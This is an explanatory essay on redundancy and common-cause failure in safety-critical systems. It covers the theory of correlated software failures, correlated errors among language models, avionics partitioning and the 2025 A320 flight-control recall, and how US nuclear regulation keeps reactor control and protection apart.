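Both positions are reasonable, but for different functions. When the two programs controlling the wing flaps on an Airbus A310 disagree by more than a set amount, the system disconnects, because the crew can still land safely. On a Swedish railway, disagreement between two programs turns the signals red. The submarine's weapons control could also stop if its channels disagreed. Its atmosphere control could not stop for long, so getting three different answers would be almost as bad as getting the same wrong answer from all three channels.

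### Why separate teams make mistakes in the same places

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains mathematically why programs can fail together even if the people who wrote them never communicated. Some situations are harder to program for than others, so different programmers tend to make mistakes in the same ones.

They imagined all the programs that teams might write for a task. For any situation *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of those programs that would fail. This is the situation's difficulty. Now pick two programs at random, independently of each other. In that situation, both fail with probability:

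θ(*x*) × θ(*x*) = θ(*x*)²

In service, nobody knows which situation will come next. The overall probability is therefore the average of θ², weighted by how often each situation occurs. Writing E for that average gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ²]

The variance, which measures how much the difficulty varies between situations, is by definition Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives the main result:

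P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every situation that occurs is equally difficult. When one program fails, the situation is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an invented task that has five possible situations.

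| Situation | How often it occurs | Share of programs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.45% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 30% |

A single program fails with an average probability of 0.0058. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.0058², or 0.000034. The actual probability is 0.0037, about 110 times higher. Even if either program alone could keep the system safe, adding the second would prevent only about a third of the failures.

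Eckhardt and Lee also worked out how many programs a majority vote might need. They assumed an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000 and a plausible spread of difficulty. Reaching one failure in a billion took 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently. The figure of 17 depends on the assumed spread, which Eckhardt and Lee had not measured.

For some inputs, extra programs make the vote less reliable. If 60% of all possible programs fail on an input, a single program fails 60% of the time, but a majority vote among three fails 65% of the time. Adding more voters raises the failure rate further, because each program is more likely to be wrong than right on that input.

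The same reasoning should apply to learned controllers, with training runs in place of programming teams. A situation that is rare in every developer's training data is likely to be difficult for most of the resulting models. Ten models trained from different random starting points could still fail in the same rare emergencies.

The formula explains why failures coincide, but it rarely gives a figure for a particular system, because engineers would need many independently developed programs to measure how difficult one situation is. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. An engineer therefore can't multiply two failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and claim a combined rate of 1 in 1,000,000.

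### Making different situations difficult

Instead of hoping that teams will differ, designers can require them to use different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to this forced diversity. If method A has difficulty θ_A and method B has difficulty θ_B, the probability that both fail becomes:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same situations tend to be difficult for both methods, and negative if situations that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Because it can be negative, the covariance, unlike a variance, can bring the result below the figure for independence. Littlewood reached a similar conclusion for redundant hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

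Suppose a submarine uses a camera and sonar to detect obstacles, and stops if either one reports something ahead. Half of its encounters occur in murky water and half in noisy water. The camera misses 1.9% of obstacles in murky water and 0.1% in noisy water, and the sonar's rates are reversed. Each misses 1% on average.

| Pair of detectors | Obstacles that both miss, per million |
|---|---|
| Two separately developed cameras | 181 |
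| Two detectors that fail independently | 100 |
| One camera and one sonar | 19 |

The camera and the sonar fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, because their weaknesses lie in different conditions. If silt also scattered the sonar's sound, much of this advantage would disappear. The designer therefore needs evidence of the conditions in which each detector fails, as well as how often it fails.

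Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to mix different methods for certain systems in which one working channel is enough. For two-out-of-three voting, they found no simple rule that avoided assumptions engineers can't verify in practice.

Forced diversity also has drawbacks. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against different software versions for the 777's flight controls because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements, which would affect every version. Airbus did use different software versions on several aircraft, and both companies used more than one type of processor.

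Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program because large language models can write them cheaply. These versions may not differ much, though. Research from 2024 found that code written by a language model varied less than the code in the model's training data, and that changing the prompts or the randomness settings did not solve the problem. Ten programs from one language model may therefore resemble the work of one programmer more than that of ten teams.

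### Do separately trained models make the same mistakes?

Large comparisons of trained models have mostly used language models, not vehicle controllers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it counted how often they gave the same answer to questions both got wrong.

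| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Matching wrong answers | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

If a designer ran two of the Helm models side by side and looked for disagreement, the check would miss about 60% of the cases where both were wrong, because their wrong answers would match. In a majority vote among three models, two matching wrong answers could outvote a correct one. One pair of models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between those two models.

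These percentages cover only cases where both models failed, so they are not values of β, which also depends on how often the second model fails when the first does. Random choice is also a low baseline for agreement, because question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, and people would probably choose the same ones. If an answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly can appear to share an error.

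Using models from different developers or with different designs helped only modestly. On the Hugging Face questions, having the same developer raised the matching rate by about 7 percentage points, and having the same basic architecture raised it by about 8. Models with neither in common still matched about 40% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for developer and architecture. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025) also found more similar mistakes among more capable models.

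Replacing a weak model in a vote with a better one should reduce the number of errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may match across models. The replacement may still be worthwhile, because two models that rarely fail can be safer than two that often fail in different ways. The designer has to measure how often both models fail and how often their wrong answers agree.

Using one model to check another has the same problem. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. A second model checking the submarine's identification of a ship could likewise approve a wrong identification if it made the same mistake.

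The paired image networks that Chen and colleagues attacked tended to make different mistakes, but this may not hold for ordinary scenes that are unfamiliar to both networks.

Kim and colleagues compared finished models, so they could not isolate the effect of training data. A developer could isolate it by training several models of the same design, some on the same recordings and some on different ones, and counting how often each pair fails together. Different recordings would help only if they covered different situations. Two navies that both recorded mostly merchant ships might produce models that both misjudge a rare research vessel.

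Using a different sensor or method gives a clearer reason to expect errors to differ. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues argue in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) that conventional redundancy leaves learned components exposed to correlated faults. They pair a car's learned perception system with a conventional algorithm that finds obstacles by laser. They can calculate in advance, from geometry, how tall an obstacle must be at a given distance for the algorithm to be certain to detect it. But the guarantee does not extend to identifying the obstacle. A similar detector on the submarine could help prevent a collision, but the crew could not use it to determine whether the vessel ahead was hostile.

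## How do aircraft and spacecraft run many critical functions on shared computers?

Running the same programs on several identical computers protects against hardware failure, but one faulty program could still disturb the others on every computer. Aircraft designers therefore put barriers between programs that share a computer. They also set limits on how often each dangerous failure may occur, and they use computers of different designs for the most critical functions.

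### From separate boxes to shared computers

Federated architectures, which give each function its own computer, remained the norm until the 1990s. By then, according to *Fault-Tolerant Systems Based on Distributed IMA Technology* (Elmahdi, 2023), the separate computers had become as heavy and bulky as aircraft could accommodate. Integrated modular avionics (IMA) replaces many of them with fewer, standard computers, each running programs for several functions.

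The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, was an early example. Its Airplane Information Management System combines flight, thrust and communications management with information about the aircraft's condition, according to *Real-Time Operating Systems and Component Integration Considerations in Integrated Modular Avionics Systems* (Krodel and Romanski, 2007). Boeing kept the primary flight controls, which move the elevators, ailerons and rudder, on separate computers.

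Airbus has seriously considered going further and putting propulsion and flight control on the same computers. Elmahdi describes a 2012 Airbus patent application in which shared computers would run the primary flight controls and could also run the flaps, propulsion, brakes, steering and hydraulics. The application doesn't show that anyone built the system.

### Partitioning, step by step

According to Rushby, partitioning is meant only to control the extra danger that comes from sharing a computer. It doesn't protect a program from a burnt-out processor, which would disable the program even if it had its own computer.

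Many modern systems follow ARINC 653, an industry standard for operating systems that run several programs on one aircraft computer. Such a computer might run programs for cabin pressure, fuel management and maintenance records.

Each program has its own area of memory. A circuit called the memory management unit checks the address whenever a program reads or writes. If the maintenance program tries to write to the area that holds the cabin pressure limit, the circuit blocks the attempt and alerts the operating system, which can then restart the maintenance program while the other two continue.

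The operating system also gives each program its own window of time within a fixed, repeating cycle called the major frame, as Lukić, Ahlbrecht and colleagues (2023) explain in *State-of-the-Art Technologies for Integrated Modular Avionics and the Way Ahead*. In a 100-millisecond frame, cabin pressure and fuel management might get 40 milliseconds each and maintenance 20. If the maintenance program gets stuck in a loop, it wastes only its own 20 milliseconds.

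Programs exchange data only along channels that engineers define before the flight. Under ARINC 653, a sampling port keeps only the latest message, which suits a pressure reading. A queuing port keeps several messages in order, which suits a list of faults. Rushby advises against making a sender wait for a reply. If the fuel program paused until the maintenance program acknowledged a message, a crash in the maintenance program could freeze the fuel program, even though the two have separate memory and processor time.

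Computers often exchange messages over a controlled form of Ethernet called AFDX. Its switches send data along designated routes, and each message takes two paths, so the receiver can use whichever copy arrives. Lukić and colleagues give its speed as up to 100 megabits per second, a thousand times faster than the older ARINC 429 links.

Fixed windows can delay a program's response to new data. For example, a pressure reading that arrives just after its program's 40-millisecond window closes has to wait 60 milliseconds for the next one. Developers also have to show that each program finishes within its window even in the slowest case, and Krodel and Romanski say this worst-case running time is very difficult to predict with sophisticated operating systems. One difficulty is the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. One program can leave it full of its own data, which makes the next program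 start slowly.

Processors with several cores make timing harder still, because programs on different cores run at the same time and compete for the same main memory. According to Lukić and colleagues, aircraft computers have generally used single-core processors because of strict certification requirements. New functions such as automated collision avoidance may need more computing power than those processors can supply.

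The barriers also depend on the software that enforces them. Designers can run every program on one full operating system, or use a small kernel to enforce the barriers and put most operating-system services inside each partition. Rushby notes that partitioning depends on much less software in the kernel design, which leaves fewer places where a mistake could disable all the barriers.

### How severity sets the allowed failure rate

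Aviation regulators classify each failure condition by its worst effect. The more severe the effect, the less often the failure condition may occur and the more rigorously developers must work.

| Severity | Typical worst effect | Allowed average rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Discomfort or minor injuries, with more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
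| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

Regulators derived the catastrophic limit from accident records and an assumed number of failure conditions. Historically, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident caused by system failures per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them. Today's rules also forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

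Elmahdi applies this scheme to the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give an Airbus A320's wings more lift at low speed. He classifies losing them as a major failure and limits it to one occurrence per million flight hours, which is stricter than the table requires. It is catastrophic if the flaps move without a command, move too fast or end up in different positions on the two wings, so he limits each of these failures to one per billion flight hours.

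He then calculates what these limits would require if shared computers ran the flaps. Each computing module could stop as often as once every 32 flight hours, because redundant modules could take over, but it could act out of control only once every 4 billion flight hours. To approach the stricter limit, he proposes modules with two halves that check each other. Both rates are design targets, and no module has demonstrated them in service. His laboratory tests covered the timing of the safety checks on one flap channel.

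Running two functions on one computer can turn two acceptable failures into an unacceptable one. Suppose losing either function is major, but losing both is catastrophic. If the functions run on separate computers that each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both computers fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If the functions share one such computer, the aircraft loses both once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures of once in a billion hours.

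Engineers can calculate how often parts will break, but not how often mistakes in software will cause failures. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets objectives for how developers write and check it. Level A, the strictest level, has 71 objectives, one of which requires tests showing that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Meeting all 71 is evidence of careful work, but it doesn't establish that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

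Partitioning limits how much software needs that care. Without it, Rushby explains, every program on a computer has to meet the standard required of the most critical one, because a fault in a minor program could disable a vital one. This requirement discourages designers from adding useful extras such as continuous self-tests.

### Searching for shared causes

The figure of once in 10 billion hours holds only if no shared cause can disable both computers. ARP4761A, the industry's guidance on safety assessment, describes three ways to look for such causes.

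- Zonal safety analysis goes through the aircraft compartment by compartment, looking for equipment that could damage its neighbours. A similar inspection might have revealed the danger from the dehumidifier near the space station's computers.
- Particular risks analysis starts from an event such as a burst tyre, a fire or a lightning strike, and traces everything the event could damage.
- Common mode analysis examines parts that the calculations treat as independent, and looks for a program, manufacturing process or maintenance mistake they might share.

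Diagrams of normal connections are not enough, because a failed part can affect other parts in ways that a working one does not. In Rushby's example, Concorde's tyres ordinarily interact with the rest of the aircraft mainly through weight and heat, but when a tyre disintegrates, pieces can penetrate the fuel tanks in the wing.

### What guidance for separate systems missed

Fleming and Leveson argued in *Improving Hazard Analysis and Certification of Integrated Modular Avionics* (2014) that partitioning and the existing assessment methods still left a gap. They quote a criticism that the original guidance suited an individual system tied to one aircraft function but paid too little attention to integration, and that more focus was needed on shared causes, cascading effects and the loss of several functions at once. Krodel and Romanski record that the 1996 edition did include common-cause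 analysis, so the criticism is about emphasis rather than complete omission.

The main example is a Boeing 747 whose leading-edge flaps retracted during take-off without a command. The aircraft received false signals that the thrust reversers on two engines were unlocked. Boeing had designed the flaps to retract when the reversers operated, because the exhaust would otherwise wear out the flap panels. The pilots received stall warnings without knowing that the flaps had moved, but they kept the aircraft flying until the flaps extended again, about 23 seconds later. Nobody had identified this possibility when the retraction logic changed.

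Fleming and Leveson acknowledge that such interactions occurred on aircraft decades before IMA, so the incident isn't evidence that shared computers were the cause. But partitioning would not have prevented it, because the false signals used a connection that the designers had approved. Fleming and Leveson predict, without offering a count to support it, that IMA will multiply such interactions, perhaps by orders of magnitude, because software can connect functions without the wiring that used to limit the number of connections.

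A change to one program can also affect another when the interface between them stays the same. Suppose the flap computer sends a signal that means "flaps extended". It could base the signal on the position of the flaps or of the pilot's lever. The flaps can take 5 to 10 seconds to catch up with the lever, and they may never move if the hydraulics fail. If developers switch from one measurement to the other, neither the signal's format nor the interface document has to change, but any program that relies on the signal could act at the wrong time.

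Revisions to the guidance have closed part of this gap. ARP4754A, published in 2010, called for safety assessments of the whole aircraft as well as of each system, and in 2023 ARP4761A explained how to carry them out. ARP4761A also added cascading effects analysis, in which engineers trace the consequences of one failure through the systems that depend on it. Engineers using this method could have traced the effects of the false reverser signals to the flaps. They would be less likely to find the change in the meaning of "flaps extended", because no part has failed. Fleming and Leveson propose extending STPA to programs that share data.

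### Computers that differ on purpose

For the most critical functions, designers often add diversity, which aviation engineers call dissimilar redundancy. They chose different parts of the system to vary on the Boeing 777, the Airbus A320 and the Space Shuttle.

The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each containing three channels with processors of different makes. Boeing used one program for all the channels but compiled it with different compilers. A flaw in one type of processor or compiler would therefore affect only one channel in each computer, but a mistake in the program itself would affect all nine. If the three computers fail, the pilots' commands can bypass them and go straight to the electronics that drive the actuators.

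On the A320, two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler elevator computers (SECs) share control of the elevators, ailerons and spoilers. The two types came from different manufacturers and used different processors. Each computer has a command half and a monitoring half with different software, so the original design used four programs. If the halves disagree, the computer disconnects and another takes over. The SECs can move the elevators if both ELACs fail. The original design also let pilots control the rudder and trim the horizontal stabilizer mechanically.

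The Shuttle concentrated its functions more heavily. During launch and landing, four identical computers ran the same primary software, which handled guidance, navigation and flight control and sent commands to the engines. At the control surfaces, three correct commands could overpower a faulty one. A fifth computer of the same type ran backup software written by a different company, Rockwell. The backup software could fly the vehicle through launch and landing but did much less than the primary software. The crew had to press a button to engage it, and no crew ever needed to during a mission.

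| Vehicle | What designers varied | What could still fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777 | Processors and compilers | All channels, through a mistake in the common program |
| Airbus A320 | Computers, processors and programs | All programs, through a mistake in common requirements |
| Space Shuttle | The backup software | All five computers, through a flaw in their common hardware design |

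The Shuttle's backup software was supposed to be independent of the primary software, but it had to follow the primary's data so that it could take over at any moment. This connection also introduced a new way to fail. About 20 minutes before the first planned launch, in April 1981, the backup would not synchronise with the primary computers, and NASA postponed the flight by two days. A small timing error had occurred when the primary software started. John Garman, a NASA software manager, estimated that the error had a 1 in 67 chance of occurring each time the computers started, which helps explain why earlier testing had missed it.

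### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 of the 124 people aboard suffered minor injuries. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US National Transportation Safety Board records, gives these figures. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators, says the dive lasted 4 to 5 seconds before the autopilot corrected it and probably occurred while control was switching between elevator aileron computers (ELACs).

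Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls needed. Radiation can do this by flipping a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the alert it sent to airlines, traced the weakness to ELAC B hardware running L104 software. In the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to return both ELACs to the previous software, L103+, before the next flight.

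The recall covered some 6,000 aircraft, over half of the worldwide A320 fleet, according to industry sources cited in Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). The share was smaller in the United States, where the aviation regulator's order, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), applied to 2,007 aircraft but estimated that only about 550 might need the change. Earlier software for the same hardware was unaffected, as was all software for another type of ELAC. Fewer aircraft had the flaw because the fleet used different versions, but each affected aircraft had it in both ELACs.

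FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that Airbus designed the L104 update to protect against loss of control in flight. Aviation engineers already had defences against flipped bits, such as storing a critical value three times and comparing the copies. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor guessed that the developers had added a function to L104 without protecting the new data it needed.

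Ladkin (2025), a safety specialist in the same discussion, suggested that L104 might contain new actions that depended on easily corrupted data. He also wondered whether its hardware was different, because regulators had told airlines to "replace or modify" the computers. The alert from Airbus largely resolves this, since airlines could load the older software onto computers that accepted it and had to replace only those that didn't.

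The cause is still uncertain, despite the quick recall. The US investigators describe the software design as a possible contributing factor, and their investigation was still open when they published these findings. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), the European regulator's updated order of July 2026, still calls the ELAC malfunction a possible factor. It allows airlines to install L103+ or later approved versions.

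If Airbus is right about the cause, the incident shows a limit of dissimilar backups. The A320 still had its SECs, but a backup can help only once the system rejects the faulty computer's commands. Here a wrong command injured people within seconds, as on Qantas flight 72. The regulators do not explain in their orders why the ELAC's own monitoring failed to prevent it. The response showed a strength of aviation practice. Airbus and the regulators acted on a plausible danger before they had proved the cause, and airlines could return to an earlier ELAC version.

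### Why partitioning cannot divide a trained network

On the submarine, separate neural networks for propulsion, sonar, weapons and atmosphere control could each run in their own partition, and engineers could control every channel between the partitions. But neural networks have unpredictable delays, which would make it hard to set the length of each time window.

A single network for all four functions has no such boundaries. The memory management unit can block a forbidden write because engineers have assigned each area of memory to a program, but the numbers in a network's shared layers aren't assigned to individual functions. Training may adjust the same number both to help recognise ships and to set the shaft speed, so blocking access for one function would change what the network does. Separate time windows don't help either, because one pass through the network can produce all the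 commands together. A developer could separate two parts of the network by cutting every connection between them, but they would then be two networks.

By Rushby's reasoning about unpartitioned software, the whole network would then need the level of assurance required for its most dangerous function. Regulators are still working out what evidence they will accept for learned components. Returning to an earlier version, as airlines did with the A320, would also affect other functions. Restoring last month's model because of a sonar fault, for example, would undo every improvement to the air supply since then.

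Dissimilar backups are easier to apply to the submarine. It could carry a simple, separately written program for atmosphere control, with its own gas sensors and a switch for the crew to engage it, as the Shuttle's crew could engage their backup. A simple backup for weapons control could hold fire when the main controller failed, but it could not take over identifying targets.

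## Why do nuclear plants keep control and protection apart?

A nuclear plant has a control system that runs the reactor from moment to moment, and a protection system that acts only to bring the reactor to a safe state. Designers keep them apart because a control system failure is one of the dangers the protection system must handle. Aircraft designers often let critical functions share a computer and rely on partitioning, but nuclear regulators limit even the connections between control and protection.

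Suppose a control system holds a reactor at full power by moving control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the chain reaction. Its neutron detector sticks at 95% of full power, so the system withdraws the rods to raise the reading. The reading doesn't change, and the real power keeps climbing. A protection system that relied on the same detector would miss the rise, but one with its own detectors can trip the reactor, which means inserting the rods quickly to stop the chain reaction.

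### Layers of defence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. Its *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) defines a protection system as everything from the sensors to the input terminals of the devices that carry out the protective action. Besides shutting down the reactor, the system sends the signals that seal the containment building or inject cooling water in a serious accident.

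Engineers arrange these defences in successive layers, called echelons of defence. The control system keeps the reactor within its normal range. If it fails, the protection system trips the reactor. If that isn't enough, emergency cooling and other engineered safety features limit the damage. Operators can also step in, using their own displays and manual controls. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) explains that a shared flaw would have to defeat all the layers to cause unacceptable harm. Engineers examining a shared part therefore need to know how many layers depend on it.

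### Four design criteria

The main American rules on separation are in the General Design Criteria, which the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, finalized in 1971.

| Criterion | What it requires | A design that would probably break it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Natural events, normal operation, maintenance, testing and accidents must not make the redundant channels lose the protection function. Designers must use techniques such as diversity as far as practical. | All channels in one room that a flood could fill |
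| 24 | Connections between protection and control must not significantly impair safety. | A trip signal that a crashed control computer can block |
| 25 | Protection must keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the systems that control the chain reaction. | A trip too slow to stop an accidental rod withdrawal from damaging fuel |
| 26 | The plant must have two independent systems, with different design principles, for controlling the chain reaction. | Two sets of control rods and nothing else |

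Criterion 26 sets different requirements for the two systems. The rods must cope with normal operation and expected disturbances, even if some of them stick. The second system only has to handle planned power changes, which many reactors do by adjusting the amount of boron dissolved in the cooling water. At least one of the two must be able to keep the reactor shut down when it is cold.

Criterion 24 leaves the most room for judgement, because it limits connections without banning them. European regulators apply a similar principle, and in 2009 they found too many connections in the European Pressurised Reactor (EPR), designed by the French company Areva. The British, French and Finnish regulators had each raised problems with its control and instrumentation, according to HSE, ASN and STUK's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009). World Nuclear News'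 *Focus on EPR's systems* (2009) quotes their objection to a "high degree of complex interconnectivity" between the control and safety systems. They said a safety system should not fail together with the control system whose failure it guards against.

The regulators raised the objection at an expensive stage, when companies were already building EPRs in Finland, France and China (Energy Daily). The British regulator closed the issue after changes to the design (World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator*).

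### How digital systems changed the policy

Regulators worried about shared flaws before plants had digital protection systems. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to search their designs for such flaws. In its 1971 criteria, the commission acknowledged that the rules on "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" were still incomplete, and told applicants to consider these failures anyway.

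Digital equipment made the problem more pressing. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022) explains that older analog circuits did not depend on software and could not combine functions to the same degree. In 1979 NRC staff assessed RESAR-414, a reactor design in which a computer-based protection system handled both reactor trips and engineered safety features. A 2020 draft of NRC's current guidance, *Branch Technical Position 7-19*, states that the defence against a software failure relied on a specified degree of separation between the layers.

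In 1993 the Commission, the group of appointed members who head NRC, adopted a policy with four points:

1. Applicants had to assess the plant's defence in depth and diversity.
2. They had to analyse each possible shared failure during each event in the plant's accident analysis.
3. If a shared failure could disable a safety function, they had to provide a diverse means of performing that function or another that would protect the plant.
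4. The control room had to have independent displays and manual controls for the most critical safety functions.

The Commission considered these shared failures too unlikely to count among the events that a plant must be built to withstand. Applicants could therefore analyse them with realistic assumptions instead of deliberately pessimistic ones. The diverse backup also did not have to meet the full standard for safety equipment, as long as it was good enough to perform its function.

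The Commission expanded the policy in May 2023. Under NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, an applicant can omit a diverse backup if it shows that other measures are adequate or that the shared failure adds little risk. In May 2024, NRC staff revised Branch Technical Position 7-19, the guidance they use to judge applicants' assessments, to implement the policy.

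### How an assessment works

The applicant first ranks the digital system by its importance to safety. A system that trips the reactor needs a detailed assessment, but a chiller that cools the control room needs a less rigorous one. If the chiller fails, operators have other ways to deal with the heat or can shut down the plant. If a minor system connects to a more important one, the applicant has to assess the minor system by the methods used for the more important one.

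Engineers then divide the design into blocks. These resemble fault containment regions, but a block can also be a piece of software that several functions use. On the submarine, the learned model would be a single block that all four functions share.

Next, the applicant tries to rule out shared flaws. It can build diversity into the system, with no common power supply, memory or engineering tool that could undo the benefit. It can also use testing, but NRC requires the tests to cover every combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change between operating modes. A device with 20 on-off inputs has 1,048,576 combinations, and more than a trillion sequences of just two combinations. Such testing might be possible for a small logic device, but not for a model that reads sonar signals.

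If a flaw remains possible, engineers assume it disables the system during each event in the accident analysis, then calculate how the rest of the plant would respond. For events that operators expect during the plant's life, the radiation release must stay within 10% of the guideline dose, and the reactor's coolant system must stay intact. For rarer accidents, the release may reach the full guideline dose, but the containment must also hold.

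If the plant would not meet these limits, the applicant can rely on an existing system, a new one or the operators. It can rely on operators only if tests of human performance show that they can act reliably in the time available. Their controls should also connect downstream of any equipment that the flaw could disable. On the submarine, a switch wired directly to the fan motor could meet this requirement, but a button that starts the fan through the model would not.

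### Lost functions and spurious actions

The analysis treats the loss of a function differently from a spurious action. Engineers assume that the loss coincides with an accident, because a missing trip may do no harm until an accident requires one. They assume that a spurious action starts an event, with no other accident under way.

A spurious action is usually noticeable, since a pump that starts without a command also changes its instrument readings. But NRC warns that it can still be worse than a complete loss of function. For example, if one of several emergency cooling channels starts while the display falsely shows that all of them are working, operators may take longer to find and correct the problem than if none had started. Reviewers are therefore expected to consider partial operation and false indications together.

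### When connections create new failures

The NRC warns that digital modifications can link functions that once had separate equipment, which can introduce new ways to fail. The functions can end up sharing networks, controllers, power supplies and operators' workstations. In its guidance, the NRC asks reviewers to consider whether one platform that controls several systems could cause a dangerous spurious action.

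The NRC notes that hidden dependencies and interactions can make a combined system significant to risk even if none of its functions is significant alone.

In its 2020 draft of the guidance, the NRC concentrated on hidden software defects. A reviewer objected in margin notes that shared processors and networks were also new sources of common-cause failure, and argued that a random hardware fault in one of these was much more likely than the obscure sequence of events needed to trigger a software defect.

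The 2024 revision partly meets this objection because it covers design defects in hardware as well as software. It still leaves random faults in shared parts, and the cascades they cause, to separate guidance on single failures. An engineer assessing the submarine would need both kinds of analysis.

### Did plants still need mandatory diversity?

Before the Commission changed its policy, *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations* (Campbell, 2022) presented the industry's case against making diversity the only remedy. Campbell wrote it for the Nuclear Energy Institute, whose members include plant operators and designers. He argued that the 1993 policy reflected a lack of digital experience and standards, and that other industries had since supplied both.

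Campbell's best argument is that diversity does not remove mistakes in system requirements if both systems follow the same requirements. Research on nuclear plant events had found that such mistakes were the leading contributing factor. He also cited blind trials in which STPA and similar methods found design errors that traditional defence-in-depth and diversity methods had not dealt with effectively.

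He added that diverse systems bring costs and complexity, which can discourage plants from replacing obsolete equipment. One utility reported that digital upgrades to its feedwater and turbine controls had cut the associated reactor trips by 74% to 95%. These figures suggest that better controls can reduce the demands on protection. Because the upgrades were to ordinary control systems, the figures are not evidence that redundant digital protection channels fail independently.

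The argument about requirements is sound, but it supports adding hazard analysis more than removing diversity. A second system built on different principles can still catch a programming mistake that the analysts missed. Campbell called the two approaches complementary. He wanted engineers to decide where diversity was necessary, and pointed out that criterion 22 mentions diversity as an example of a design technique.

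Dorman, who led the NRC's staff, agreed that risk analysis could play a larger role, but wrote that there was too little experience to be confident in any estimate of how often digital common-cause failures occur. For the most important systems, staff would therefore not accept a calculation that good design had made such a failure rare. The applicant could instead assume that the failure happens and calculate the added risk, without estimating a beta-factor for the software.

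Suppose a plant needs a particular protective action once in 100 years, and a shared flaw always prevents it. If the remaining defences fail on 1 in 1,000 such occasions, the flaw adds a risk of core damage of 1 in 100,000 per year. That is ten times the NRC's threshold of 1 in a million per year, so the applicant would have to do more. If they fail on only 1 in 100,000 occasions, the added risk is 1 in 10 million per year, below the threshold. The applicant must also show that the added risk of a large early release of radiation is below 1 in 10 million per year.

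The result is only as reliable as the analysis of the remaining defences. If those defences share the flaw, the figure of 1 in 100,000 is meaningless. The NRC cautions that some plants' risk models leave out digital components and the dependencies between systems.

The Commission gave applicants more flexibility on manual controls than its staff had proposed. Dorman had rejected the industry's request to apply risk analysis to these controls, because operators would need independent controls to run critical safety functions if a flaw disabled the digital system. The Commission kept the requirement for independent manual controls but let applicants propose another approach if the plant would be equally safe.

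### What Part 53 changes

In March 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Part 53 is optional, and the older rules remain in place. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) explains that the older rules suited reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other types had to request exemptions.

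The General Design Criteria belong to the older rules. Under Part 53, an applicant instead defines functional design criteria for its own plant's safety features, as eCFR's *§ 53.420 Functional design criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* sets out. This gives designers more freedom in how they separate control from protection, but they must justify more of their choices.

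That freedom has limits. The applicant's evidence must cover "interdependent effects throughout the commercial nuclear plant" (eCFR's *§ 53.440 Design requirements*). Part 53 also defines defence in depth as two or more independent and redundant layers, without relying exclusively on any one layer, however robust. A plant that relied on one learned model for both control and protection would not fit that definition. The Commission had also told staff to apply the 2023 policy on shared digital failures under any set of licensing rules.

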